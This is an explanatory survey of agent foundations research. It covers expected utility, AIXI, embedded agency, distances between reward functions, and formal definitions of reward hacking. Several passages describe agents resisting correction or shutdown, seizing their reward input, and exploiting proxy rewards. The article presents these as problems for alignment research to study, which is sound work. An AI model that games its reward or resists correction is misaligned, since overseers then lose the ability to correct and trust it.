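# Agent foundations and formal definitions of alignment between agents

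## What agent foundations is and the model of an agent it starts from

Agent foundations is a branch of AI alignment research in which mathematicians, computer scientists and philosophers try to state precisely what an agent is and what it means for one agent to be aligned with another. An agent is any system that people can usefully describe as choosing actions to reach goals based on its beliefs. A person is an agent, and a chess program arguably is too. One agent is aligned with another when its choices advance the other's goals. Researchers call the agent on whose behalf it acts, usually a person, the principal. They ask what must be true of two agents for the first to be aligned with the second, and how anyone could find or build an agent that meets those conditions.

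The first half is hard because "goal", "belief" and "choice" have settled mathematical meanings only for an idealised agent that stands outside the world it acts on, and no real agent does. In *My research agenda in agent foundations*, Alex Altair compares the theory he hopes for to Newton's *Principia* and to the Church–Turing thesis, which identified the informal idea of a mechanical procedure with what a certain simple machine can compute. He calls the field "pre-paradigmatic", meaning that its researchers do not yet understand even their basic objects of study. Some of them ask what an ideal agent should do, others ask which systems count as agents, and others ask how to design agents that are safe or limited in principle.

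### Where the programme came from

The name "agent foundations" comes from the title of a research agenda by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley, California. MIRI announced the agenda paper and six supporting papers on particular problems in December 2014, in *Our new technical research agenda overview*. It retitled the agenda in 2016 to distinguish it from a second line of research that it meant to pursue in parallel. In the retitled paper, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) call a smarter-than-human system "aligned" if it reliably pursues beneficial goals, and they split the task of building such a system into three challenges.

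The first is reliable agent design, the problem of making an agent that pursues the goals its designers give it, even in situations they never imagined. The second is error tolerance. Designers will make mistakes, so the agent has to accept correction or shutdown, a property that Soares and Fallenstein call corrigibility. By default, an agent with a goal has a reason to resist both. The third is value specification, the problem of giving the agent the right goal. Suppose that programmers train a system on scenes of happy people labelled "good" and scenes of suffering people labelled "bad". The simplest rule that fits the labels may be that people value human-shaped things that look happy, and a system that learned this rule might build cheerful animatronic dolls.

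Soares and Fallenstein use a 2002 experiment to explain why they want theory as well as the engineer's usual method of building something and testing it. Bird and Layzell ran an evolutionary search for a circuit that would oscillate. The search turned the tracks of a circuit board into a crude radio, which picked up oscillating signals from nearby computers. A simulation that contained only the features its designers thought relevant would not have revealed that solution. For a very capable system, Soares and Fallenstein therefore want more than passed tests. They want a precise statement of the problem the system solves and a reason to expect that it solves it. Finding that reason has to wait until such systems exist, but work on the statement can begin before then.

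Soares and Fallenstein use computer chess as their model for this kind of progress. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no mechanism could play chess, since no move follows by necessity from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described perfect play in terms of a tree of possible moves, searched backwards from the end. Nobody can search the full tree, but without the idea of it, it is difficult to explain why any practical shortcut works. Agent foundations is meant to provide a similar theoretical basis for alignment. Soares and Fallenstein raise the objection that much of their list looks like general AI theory and would help people build powerful systems of any kind. They reply that rough methods may be enough to make a system powerful, but they doubt such methods could make it aligned. People still dispute this forecast about how powerful AI would arrive.

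Five years later, *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) reorganised the problems around the single difficulty that an embedded agent is part of the world it reasons about, which is larger than the agent and can change it. The paper describes four areas in which theory fails for such an agent. Decision theory concerns what it means for the agent to choose. Embedded world-models are about how a small agent can represent a large world. Robust delegation concerns an agent that hands its goals on to a more intelligent successor, and subsystem alignment concerns parts of an agent that come to work against the whole. Demski and Garrabrant warn that these are four views of one problem, and they do overlap. For example, an agent can rewrite itself only because it consists of parts.

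### Choice by expected utility

All of this work takes its bearings from one model of choice, which economists and philosophers developed well before anyone applied it to machines. The agent has a set of actions open to it. The world may be in any of several states, which the agent does not control, and each action in each state leads to an outcome. The agent's beliefs give every state a probability. Its utility function gives every outcome a number, higher for outcomes it likes better. The expected utility of an action $f$ is then the average of the utilities it might bring, with each one weighted by the probability of the state $s$ that would bring it:

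$$U(f)=\sum_{s} P(s)\,u(f(s))$$

The agent takes the action for which this number is highest.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) illustrates the scheme with a walker deciding whether to carry an umbrella. Suppose she assigns a utility of 10 to staying dry without an umbrella, 6 to staying dry with one, and 0 to getting soaked, and she puts the chance of rain at 0.3.

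| Action | No rain (0.7) | Rain (0.3) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the umbrella | 10 | 0 | 7 |
| Take the umbrella | 6 | 6 | 6 |

She leaves the umbrella at home. If the chance of rain were 0.5, the two figures would be 5 and 6 and she would take it; her choice changes at 0.4. An observer who sees her set out with an umbrella cannot tell whether she thinks rain is likely or just hates getting wet, because her choice depends on her beliefs and goals together. This matters a good deal for inferring an agent's goals from its behavior.

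An agent that acts many times chooses a policy, which is a rule that gives its action for every history of observations. It chooses among policies with the same calculation it would use to choose a single action.

### What the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem assumes and shows

The model does not explain why goals should take the form of numbers or why an agent should care about their average. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern addressed both questions in 1944. They started only with preferences over lotteries, which give prizes with known probabilities, and set four conditions on those preferences.

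Completeness requires that, given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. Transitivity requires that if it likes $B$ at least as much as $A$, and $C$ at least as much as $B$, it likes $C$ at least as much as $A$. Continuity requires that if the agent ranks $B$ between $A$ and $C$, there is some lottery over $A$ and $C$ that it finds as good as $B$. Independence requires that if the agent likes $B$ at least as much as $A$, mixing the same chance of the same third prize into both does not change that.

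The theorem is that an agent's preferences meet all four conditions if and only if there is a utility function such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. This does not imply that the agent calculates anything or contains a utility function. The conditions also don't restrict what the agent's goals can be, so an agent that wants only paperclips can satisfy them as well as a morally good agent can.

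The theorem also lets us choose the zero point and unit of utility, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit differ in zero point and in the size of a degree. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone ranks three holidays, with Amsterdam worst, Bangkok in the middle and Cardiff best. She is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1, Bangkok must be 3/4, but we could also set Amsterdam to 1 and Cardiff to 5, which makes Bangkok 4. The second scale is four times the first plus one, and multiplying utilities by a positive number and adding a constant never changes the preferences they describe. The same change turns the walker's utilities into 41, 25 and 1 and the expected utilities into 29 and 25, so the umbrella still stays at home.

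Preferences alone therefore don't let us compare one agent's utilities with another's. Two people may agree about every lottery over the three cities even though one thinks Cardiff is wonderful and the other thinks it is only the least bad of the three. This makes preferences an awkward starting point for a theory of alignment, which has to relate the goals of two agents.

Some of the four conditions are easier to defend than others. The usual defence of transitivity is the money pump. Someone who prefers $B$ to $A$, $C$ to $B$ and $A$ to $C$ will pay a little to swap $C$ for $A$, trade back up through $B$ to $C$, and pay again, until the money runs out. Completeness has weaker support, and many philosophers deny that rationality demands it. Independence has a famous counterexample from the economist Maurice Allais. In a draw of one hundred tickets, most people would rather have 2,400 dollars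 for certain than a gamble that pays 2,500 on 33 tickets, 2,400 on 66 and nothing on one. If the 2,400 dollars that both options pay on those 66 tickets is replaced with nothing, many of the same people switch to the gamble. No utility function allows both choices, because the first requires $0.34\,u(2400)$ to exceed $0.33\,u(2500)+0.01\,u(0)$ and the second requires the opposite. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists such attitudes to risk among four standing challenges to expected utility, alongside infinite values, goods that resist comparison and beliefs too vague for a single probability. The theorem therefore describes a rather special kind of agent, and people, the principals whom researchers most want to serve, often do not fit it.

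Von Neumann and Morgenstern also took the probabilities as given. In 1954, Leonard Savage showed how to recover both the probabilities and the utilities from preferences, but the agent must have preferences over every assignment of outcomes to states. These include an "act" that gives the walker a miserable wet stroll whether or not it rains, even though she could never perform it.

### AIXI, the ideal agent

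Savage's agent can start with any beliefs. In 2000, Marcus Hutter's *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* gave the agent universal starting beliefs by combining decision theory with Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction. Hutter called this agent AIXI.

AIXI and its environment take turns. AIXI sends out an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward, which is a number. AIXI does not know what produces these returns, so it considers every computer program that could. Each program receives a weight before any evidence comes in, and these weights make up AIXI's prior. The weight halves with every extra bit of length, so that simple explanations count for more. When a program's output conflicts with what has actually happened, AIXI drops it. It then looks ahead over all the sequences of actions and returns that remain possible, adds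 up the reward in each, weights the sums by the surviving programs, and takes the first step of the best plan:

$$a_t=\arg\max_{a_t}\sum_{e_t}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{e_m}\,(r_t+\cdots+r_m)\sum_{p\,:\,U(p,\,a_{1:m})=e_{1:m}}2^{-\ell(p)}$$

Here $a$ is an action, $e$ is the environment's response, $r$ is the reward contained in that response, and $m$ is the final turn. The last sum runs over the programs $p$, of length $\ell(p)$, that output those responses when given those actions as input on a universal computer $U$.

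No computer can run AIXI's calculation. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, 2012) describes AIXI as more a formal definition than an algorithm. The definition has been very useful because it gives researchers a fully specified, extremely capable agent to reason about. However, AIXI is not aligned with anyone. It maximises a reward that it receives as input, and Soares and Fallenstein point out that agents that excel at this are likely to seize control of the input rather than pursue what the reward was meant to represent.

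### Where the model fails for an agent inside its world

Demski and Garrabrant use two characters to explain the trouble. Alexei, the kind of agent AIXI describes, plays a video game. He sees the screen, presses the buttons, and can hold the whole game in his head, and nothing in the game can touch him. Emmy lives in the real world and is made of the same stuff as everything else in it.

Emmy's first problem is that she is smaller than her world, so she cannot store even one complete and accurate hypothesis about it. Bayesian learning works by eliminating hypotheses, and its guarantees depend on the true hypothesis being among those it starts with. AIXI has the same problem when its environment contains another AIXI, because it considers only computable environments and an environment containing an AIXI is not computable. Even an agent that has the right model may lack the time to work out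 what follows from it. Soares and Fallenstein give the example of someone who knows exactly which complicated machine is inside a box but still cannot tell which chute the ball will drop from.

Theorists have made progress on the case of two AIXIs. Researchers at MIRI expanded AIXI's list of possible environments to include machines that can consult a "reflective oracle", a mathematical device that answers questions about machines with access to that same oracle. The agent and its environment then belong to the same class of machines. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) builds on this to define agents that predict their own actions as well as their surroundings, and proves that such agents can form consistent predictions of one another. These agents are still idealised, with unlimited computation. They can handle a world that contains their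 equals, but there is no comparable theory for a mind much smaller than its world.

The second failure concerns choice. In the umbrella table, the walker's action is a free variable, so she can fill in both rows and compare them. But if she is part of the world she models, her action is one more fact in the model, which she will learn if the model is good enough. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of an agent that wants money and can take either a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill. Suppose it already knows that it will take the five. To calculate the expected utility of taking the ten, it must condition on an event of probability zero, which means dividing by zero. An agent that reasons by formal proof can do worse. In logic, "if I take the ten, I get nothing" is true of any agent that does not take the ten. Using Löb's theorem, a result about statements that refer to their own provability,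 the agent can prove such a statement and take the five because of it, which makes the statement true.

Adding a little uncertainty does not reliably solve this problem, because an agent that thinks it would turn right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits will judge turning right by what damaged agents do.

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, tested the most direct repair of AIXI, which is to have it predict its own actions by the same method as everything else. They considered a simple environment that returns each action, a 0 or a 1, as the reward. They proved that for some sequences of actions, the probability the modified agent assigns to the true sequence of rewards falls to zero, whereas the original AIXI's stays above a fixed positive level. This is a worst-case result in which an adversary picks the actions,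 and nobody knows whether the agent would ever choose such a sequence itself. A small change to how the agent normalises its probabilities also restores learning whenever the environment is deterministic.

The model fails in a third way because Emmy can change, and there can be more than one of her. Nothing in AIXI's environment can overwrite its policy, but a program on a real computer can be edited, damaged or copied, and a capable one might rewrite itself or build a successor. The standard model treats the utility function as fixed and gives the agent no way to consider whether its next version will share it. The agent also cannot settle this by working out everything its successor would do, because it would then already have to be as clever as the successor.

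The problem of choice also arises when an agent plays against a copy of itself. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both defect than if both cooperate. The usual analysis varies one player's move while holding the other's fixed. If a deterministic program plays against an exact copy of itself, this is impossible, because the two moves must match. Soares and Fallenstein ask whether the point extends to a copy written in another programming language, or to one that makes the same move only 98 per cent of the time.

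### Alignment and cooperation

People usually use that game to illustrate cooperation, which is easy to confuse with alignment. Soares and Fallenstein themselves want an agent that will "assist and cooperate with its programmers".

Suppose a woman does the weekly shopping for a friend with a bad back. She likes dark bread but buys white because he eats white, and when the shop has run out, she picks the loaf he would have picked. Her choices while she shops serve his goals, whether or not she gains anything from the trip. This makes her aligned with him, which doesn't require him to be aligned with her. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) defines the machine version, the "agent alignment problem", as the problem of creating agents that behave in accordance with the user's intentions.

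Two parents on one street who take turns driving both their children to school are cooperating. Each wants free mornings and has no particular interest in the other's. Each does better by his own utility function than he would have done alone, and neither function has changed. Cooperation needs no agreement about goals, and it lasts while both sides gain. It may well stop when one of the children gets a bicycle, because that child's parent no longer needs the other to drive.

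The two relations differ most clearly in the case of the copies. Each copy wants a high reward for itself, so their goals conflict and they are not aligned, even though their code is identical. Meulemans and colleagues show that an agent which treats its own choice as evidence about what a similar agent will choose can still rationally cooperate with its twin, where classical game theory prescribes defection. It cooperates because mutual cooperation gives it a higher reward than mutual defection. An agent aligned with its twin would cooperate even if it expected the twin to defect, since the twin likes that outcome best.

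## Measuring how far two agents' goals agree

A person who hands a task to an agent would like to know how closely its goals match her own, preferably as a number. That number can't be read directly from their utility functions, because the zero point and unit of each utility scale are arbitrary. A sound measure of agreement must therefore give the same answer whichever scales they use. Researchers have proposed measures that range from a strict yes or no to a continuous score. Nearly all assume that the person and the agent assign utilities to the same outcomes.

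### Equal utilities and equal rankings

Let $u$ be the person's utility function and $v$ the agent's. By the strictest definition, the two agree only if there are numbers $a>0$ and $b$ such that, for every outcome $x$,

$$v(x)=a\,u(x)+b$$

One definition counts an agent as aligned with a person exactly when the two have the same preferences over all lotteries. If such an agent also shares the person's beliefs, it will make every choice as she would, including choices under risk. But the definition doesn't measure degrees of agreement. It excludes both an agent that disagrees with her about the value of one biscuit and one that wants the opposite of everything she wants. It also excludes an agent with harmless preferences of its own, such as preferences about the layout of its memory.

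A condition from the alignment researcher Gordon Worley compares rankings instead. The agent is aligned with the person over a set of choices $X$ if, for all $x$ and $y$ in $X$,

$$u(x)\le u(y)\;\Rightarrow\;v(x)\le v(y)$$

Worley wanted to leave the agent free to have preferences where the person has none, but the formula does the reverse. If the person is indifferent between $x$ and $y$, the condition applies in both directions, so the agent must be indifferent too. Yet an agent that is indifferent between all options satisfies the condition. Replacing both signs with $<$ fixes both problems. The agent's favourite choice is then always one of the person's favourites, because if the person preferred something else, the agent would too. The condition also works with preference orderings alone, which is useful because people may not have utility functions.

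Rankings don't show how much better one outcome is than another, which matters when there is risk. Suppose a courier can deliver a parcel tomorrow, deliver it next week, or lose it. The customer values these outcomes at 10, 9 and 0, and the courier values them at 10, 1 and 0, so they rank them identically. A slow road guarantees delivery next week, while a fast road gives an even chance of delivery tomorrow or loss. The slow road has an expected value of 9 for the customer and 1 for the courier, and the fast road has an expected value of 5 for both. The courier therefore takes the fast road, even though the customer would prefer the slow one. We could require the agents to agree about lotteries as well as outcomes, but that is the strict definition again.

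### Correlation and the hundred plans

The obvious graded measure is the correlation between the two utility functions. Someone chooses a probability distribution $D$ over outcomes, which fixes how much each outcome counts, and computes

$$\rho=\frac{\operatorname{Cov}_D(u,v)}{\sqrt{\operatorname{Var}_D(u)\,\operatorname{Var}_D(v)}}$$

The result lies between −1 and 1, and changes of scale or zero point do not affect it. It equals 1 only when the strict definition holds for every outcome with nonzero probability under $D$.

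Now take 100 plans. The person and the agent agree about all but the last.

| Plan | 1 | 2 | … | 98 | 99 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person's utility | 1 | 2 | … | 98 | 99 | 0 |
| Agent's utility | 1 | 2 | … | 98 | 99 | 100 |

If every plan counts equally, each utility function has a variance of 833.25 and their covariance is 783.75, so the correlation is about 0.94. The two functions also rank 98 per cent of the pairs of plans (4,851 of 4,950) in the same order. The agent still picks plan 100, which is the worst plan for the person.

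Adding more plans raises the correlation but leaves the outcome as bad. With $n$ plans built in the same way, the correlation is $1-6/(n+1)$, which is 0.994 for a thousand plans. The correlation can also be low when the outcome is good. If the person and the agent both value plan 100 at 100, but the agent ranks the other 99 in the reverse of the person's order, the correlation is −0.94 and the agent still picks the person's favourite.

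Correlation averages over outcomes drawn from $D$, but an agent that optimises picks the outcome it ranks highest. We can change $D$ to reflect this. In the original example, giving plan 100 half the weight lowers the correlation to −0.21. But whoever chooses that distribution must already suspect plan 100. If $D$ instead puts all the weight on the plan the agent actually chooses, the correlation is undefined.

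### Distances between reward functions

Agents that act many times need a measure that covers sequences of choices. In reinforcement learning, which trains systems by rewarding them, the goal is a reward function $R(s,a,s')$. It gives a number to each step in which action $a$ leads from state $s$ to state $s'$. The value of a policy $\pi$ is the total reward it can expect,

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^t R(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\Big]$$

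where the discount $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Engineers often have a system learn its reward function from people's choices or demonstrations, and they would like to know how far the learned function is from the true one.

*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) explains why comparing two reward functions entry by entry does not measure how far they agree. Multiplying a reward function by a thousand changes its entries greatly but leaves its ranking of policies the same. A reward function with very small entries is nearly equal to its negative, yet the two rank policies in opposite orders.

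A good distance between reward functions should be zero whenever the two rank all policies alike. Three kinds of change preserve this ranking. The first is rescaling the reward by a positive constant. The second is potential shaping, which adds $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ to the reward for some function $\Phi$ of the state. If $\Phi$ is nearness to a door, a robot gains reward as it approaches and loses reward as it retreats. Over a whole journey these terms cancel, apart from $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends on where the robot starts and not on what it does. The third is moving reward between the possible results of an action while keeping the expected reward the same. Skalse and Abate proved that two reward functions rank all policies alike exactly when some combination of these changes turns one into the other.

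*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) introduced the distance known as EPIC, short for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison. It first replaces each reward function with a standard version that shaping cannot alter:

$$C(R)(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S')-R(s,A,S')-\gamma R(S,A,S')\big]$$

Here $S$, $S'$ and $A$ are random states and actions, which EPIC draws independently from chosen distributions. It then takes the correlation $\rho$ between the two standard versions and turns it into a distance,

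$$D=\sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

which is 0 for perfect correlation and 1 for perfect opposition.

EPIC draws the states in each step independently, so many of the steps it samples could never happen, such as a robot going from the cellar to the roof in one move. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) argues that a learned reward function gives inaccurate values for such steps because they lie outside its training data. It proposes a variant, DARD, that follows the environment's real transitions. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) addresses the case where transition data is sparse.

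Skalse and colleagues wanted a distance with a stronger guarantee. Their STARC metrics standardise a reward function for shaping and for the movement of reward between results, divide it by its size, and measure the distance between the two functions that remain:

$$d(R_1,R_2)=m\!\left(\frac{c(R_1)}{n(c(R_1))},\frac{c(R_2)}{n(c(R_2))}\right)$$

In this formula, $c$ standardises the reward function, $n$ measures size and $m$ measures distance. One way to build $c$ is to fix any policy, compute its expected reward $V(s)$ from each state $s$ onwards, and replace $R(s,a,s')$ with the expected value of $R(s,a,S')-V(s)+\gamma V(S')$.

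The STARC distance gives upper and lower bounds on worst-case regret, the most a principal could lose when someone improves a policy using the wrong reward function. A small distance therefore limits the possible loss, and a large distance means a serious loss is possible. Any other distance with both bounds must agree with STARC up to constant factors. By this standard, EPIC has neither bound. But STARC requires knowledge of how the environment responds to actions, which EPIC was designed not to need.

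Such a guarantee bounds the person's loss by a constant times the distance, and the constant depends on the environment, so a small distance is reassuring only if the constant is also known. In the example of the hundred plans, if the plans are equally weighted actions in a world with a single state, EPIC reduces to ordinary correlation and gives a distance of 0.17 on its scale from 0 to 1. A STARC metric that uses Euclidean length gives 0.34 on a scale from 0 to 2. The person still gets her worst plan, which is consistent with the theorem. With a million plans, the STARC distance falls to about 0.0035 and she still loses everything she could lose, so the constant must be at least 288.

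*The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda* asks what an agent should do when it knows only that its reward function lies within some distance of the ideal one. Maximising that reward function may not be best. For instance, an agent that instead chose at random among its ten favourite plans would pick plan 100 only one time in ten.

### Conflict within a population

A single distance also hides that two agents may agree on one subject and clash on another. *Quantifying Misalignment Between Agents* (Kierans, Ghosh and colleagues, 2024) describes a shop's recommender system that serves a busy parent well on the weekly groceries by quickly bringing up the usual items. Late one night after a holiday, the same system tempts the parent into buying a pile of discounted decorations, which the parent later returns. The shop loses as well, because the system maximised the total at checkout without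 subtracting returns.

Kierans and colleagues therefore score misalignment separately for each "problem area" and for a whole population of people and machines. The score is the probability that two randomly chosen members hold conflicting goals. When each member holds one goal and all the goals exclude one another, it is

$$P(\text{misaligned})=\frac{\sum_{i\ne j}|G_i|\,|G_j|}{|\Omega|^2}$$

where $|G_i|$ is the number of members who hold goal $i$ and $|\Omega|$ is the size of the population. If six of ten members want one thing and four want another, the score is $(24+24)/100$, or 0.48.

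This is a sensible way to describe a divided population, but it works poorly for one person and one agent. If their goals exclude each other, the formula gives 1/2, even though the two will certainly conflict. This happens because the formula allows the same member to be drawn twice, while the written definition requires two different members. The score also doesn't reflect which option either party would choose, or how much the other would lose by it.

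Kierans and colleagues make a mistake when they try to include the strength of goals. In one case study, a self-driving car and a pedestrian both want to avoid colliding with each other, with weights of 0.50 and 0.90. By the paper's definition, a goal never conflicts with itself, so the misalignment should be zero. But in the June 2024 version, they drop the conflict term and average the weights, which gives 0.70. By this method, two parties who both cared as much as possible about avoiding the collision would be the most misaligned.

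### When a proxy is safe to optimise

Often the principal knows that the agent has a somewhat different goal, because she gave it a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what she wants. She may care less about the size of the difference than about whether improvement on the proxy could ever make things worse. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, turn this into a definition. Two reward functions are hackable if there are policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

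$$J_1(\pi)<J_1(\pi')\quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi)>J_2(\pi')$$

Two reward functions are hackable if switching from one policy to another can be an improvement by one function and a loss by the other. If no such pair of policies exists, the functions are unhackable. The proxy may then give two policies the same score when the principal prefers one of them, but it never scores the worse one higher.

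In one example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Each room has a value, and the robot either cleans it or doesn't.

| True values (attic, bedroom, kitchen) | Proxy values | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | Unhackable |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Hackable: the proxy favours the attic over the other two rooms together |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | Unhackable |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Hackable: the proxy favours the attic and bedroom over the kitchen |

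Leaving things out is sometimes harmless, but a small change in the values can make it harmful.

The main theorem covers all stochastic policies, which may choose their actions at random. Over this set, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank all policies in the same order or one of them gives every policy the same value, so no useful simplification of the true reward is unhackable.

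This follows from the fact that a policy's value is linear. Let $F^\pi(s,a)$ be the expected number of times that policy $\pi$ takes action $a$ in state $s$, with later visits discounted. Then

$$J(\pi)=\sum_{s,a}R(s,a)\,F^\pi(s,a)$$

We can picture each policy as a point whose coordinates are these visit counts, and each reward function as a direction in which value rises. Since a policy can mix actions in any proportions, the points fill a solid region, and a small step in any direction from a point inside it reaches another policy. If value rises to the north under one reward function and to the east under the other, a step to the north-west gains value under the first and loses it under the second. Such a step exists unless the two directions coincide, in which case the functions rank policies identically, or one function is flat and has no direction.

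The robot in the first row of the table shows that a proxy that looked safe can be hackable once policies may be random. Cleaning the kitchen for certain has a true value of 1 and a proxy value of 0, while tossing a coin to decide whether to clean the attic has a value of 1/2 on both. The coin toss therefore scores higher on the proxy but has a lower true value, which makes the proxy hackable. Considering only policies that score nearly as well as possible on the proxy doesn't help, because those policies also fill a solid region.

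Unhackability is less restrictive when the set of policies is finite. As long as at least two of the policies differ in their visit counts, every reward function has an unhackable partner that is neither flat nor equivalent to it. The proof gradually turns the true reward towards a function that reverses the order of some pair of policies. A pair must tie before it reverses, so at the first new tie, the function treats as equal some policies that the true reward ranks differently, but it reverses no pair. With some care, the path avoids flat functions. The theorem covers the deterministic policies of a finite environment, since there are finitely many of them. But it shows only that some such proxy exists, and the one a designer has in mind may not qualify.

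Unhackability is a very strict requirement, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge. A policy that scores badly on the proxy but very well on the true goal counts against the proxy, even if an agent is unlikely to find that policy. An agent learning to wash dishes, for example, is unlikely to stumble on a solution to climate change. A hackable proxy may also never cause harm in practice. Skalse and colleagues cite experiments in which Pan and colleagues built proxies by hand for nine settings and found reward hacking in five. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls the definition clearly too restrictive. It asks for a definition that separates reasonable proxies from unrelated reward functions and specifies how poor the true result must be to count as hacking, and it proposes one based on correlation. This better describes what engineers mean by a decent proxy that went wrong, but it gives up the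 guarantee that a policy with a higher proxy score is never worse on the true goal. The example of the hundred plans shows why that guarantee is valuable.

### Goals that leave something out

The unhackability theorem shows that harm is possible, and *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) identifies conditions under which it is certain. In the paper's model, the state of the world has $L$ attributes, and the person wants more of each. Resources are limited, so more of one attribute eventually means less of another, and each attribute has a minimum value. The agent receives a proxy that depends on only some of the attributes and keeps changing the world to increase the proxy's value.

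If this process converges, every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its minimum. If a missing attribute were still above its minimum, the agent could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy, and score higher on the proxy.

"Consequences of Misaligned AI" gives the example of a system that recommends posts to users. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The agent's proxy includes only revenue and engagement, which are easier to measure. Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1, diversity and well-being start at 7, and none can fall below zero. As the agent raises revenue and engagement together, utility climbs from 16 to 20, when all four stand at 5, and an observer who checked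 then would judge the proxy a success. Utility then falls to about 14 as diversity and well-being drop to zero.

Reaching the floor need not be a disaster if the floor is high or if gains in other attributes make up for the loss. The second theorem gives the exact condition for disaster. Suppose that, for every level of utility $u$, the set of feasible states at least as good as $u$ is compact, which here means that no attribute can run off to infinity while the state stays that good. Then any incomplete proxy will push utility below any level you name, provided that the floor of a missing attribute is low enough. The converse also holds, so without compactness this guarantee disappears. For example, if utility is the sum of two attributes and that sum cannot exceed 10, the agent can trade one for the other without end and the person loses nothing. The proof needs trades that get steadily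 worse, as they do when each further unit of an attribute adds less utility and takes more resources to produce.

The result also depends on the proxy staying fixed and the agent never stopping. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the person can do better if she updates the proxy as the world changes, or if the reward function can refer to the whole state.

A proxy can also fail by rewarding something the true reward function does not. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) studies a reward function that is correct except that it gives a small reward for reaching an instrumental goal, which is useful only as a means. In its main example, the final goal gives a large reward $M$, but the agent must then wait a very long time in an ordinary state before it can try again. If the proxy gives $M/20$ for each moment at the instrumental goal, the agent earns a higher average reward by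 staying there forever, never reaching the final goal, than by repeatedly pursuing it. A designer who inspected the function entry by entry could easily think the error unimportant, since it affects only one state and is a twentieth of the main reward.

### Alignment between players of a game

So far the person has only received the results of the agent's choice, but in a game the result depends on both parties' choices. Game theorists have a clear intuition that players' incentives are least aligned in a constant-sum game, where one player's gain is always the other's loss, and most aligned in a common-payoff game, where both always receive the same amount. The open problem was how to measure alignment in games between these extremes, even with only two players who have two moves each.

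A natural first measure of agreement is the correlation between the two players' payoffs. Consider a prisoner's dilemma that gives each player 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. The correlation is −0.69. But correlation gives both players the same score, even if one always cooperates and the other always defects. It also weights all four outcomes equally, including any that no sensible player would bring about.

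Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on the theory of alignment, suggested measuring what a player does for the other. Suppose that player $A$ uses strategy $\alpha$ and player $B$ uses strategy $\beta$, where a strategy may mix moves at random. The alignment of $B$ with $A$ is

$$a_{B/A}(\alpha,\beta)=\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\alpha,\beta}[u_A]-\min_{\beta'}\mathbb{E}_{\alpha,\beta'}[u_A]}{\max_{\beta'}\mathbb{E}_{\alpha,\beta'}[u_A]-\min_{\beta'}\mathbb{E}_{\alpha,\beta'}[u_A]}$$

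This score is 1 if $B$ does the best it could for $A$, given what $A$ is doing, and 0 if it does the worst. It doesn't depend on the zero point or unit of $A$'s utility, and the two players can have different scores. If we treat the agent with the hundred plans as $B$ and the person as $A$, the agent scores 0, a result that correlation did not give.

The formula does not contain $B$'s utility function, so a player who cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma scores 1 whatever the reason. Even a selfish program that cooperates with its copy only to increase its own reward scores 1. The score therefore measures how good an action is for the other player, and is little evidence of whether the agent would act as well in the next game. If we took the "game" to be everything the agent will ever do, a high score would mean little more than that the agent's behaviour is good for $A$, which is what we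 wanted to explain.

The score depends on $B$'s goals once we add an assumption about how $B$ chooses. If $B$ always makes the move that is best for itself, it scores 0 in the prisoner's dilemma and in constant-sum games, and 1 in common-payoff games, which matches intuition. The 0 in constant-sum games comes from $B$'s self-interest, since a selfless $B$ could still score 1. Assuming a Nash equilibrium instead sometimes leaves the score undefined. In a Nash equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing only its own strategy. In matching pennies, where one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ, each player in equilibrium shows heads half the time. Nothing $B$ does then affects $A$'s expected payoff, so the formula divides zero by zero. Letting $B$ move after seeing $A$'s choice avoids this problem.

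### Delegation games

An agent may also score low on Kosoy's measure because it is incompetent, even if it wants the best for its principal. In *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, Sourbut, Hammond and Wood separate what agents want from how well they pursue it. In a delegation game, each of several people has one agent, and only the agents act. In their example, two self-driving cars each choose between the autobahn and a road along the beach. The cars' own utilities are as follows, with the first car's listed first.

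| | Second car: autobahn | Second car: beach road |
|---|---|---|
| First car: autobahn | 3, 3 | 6, 2 |
| First car: beach road | 2, 6 | 0, 0 |

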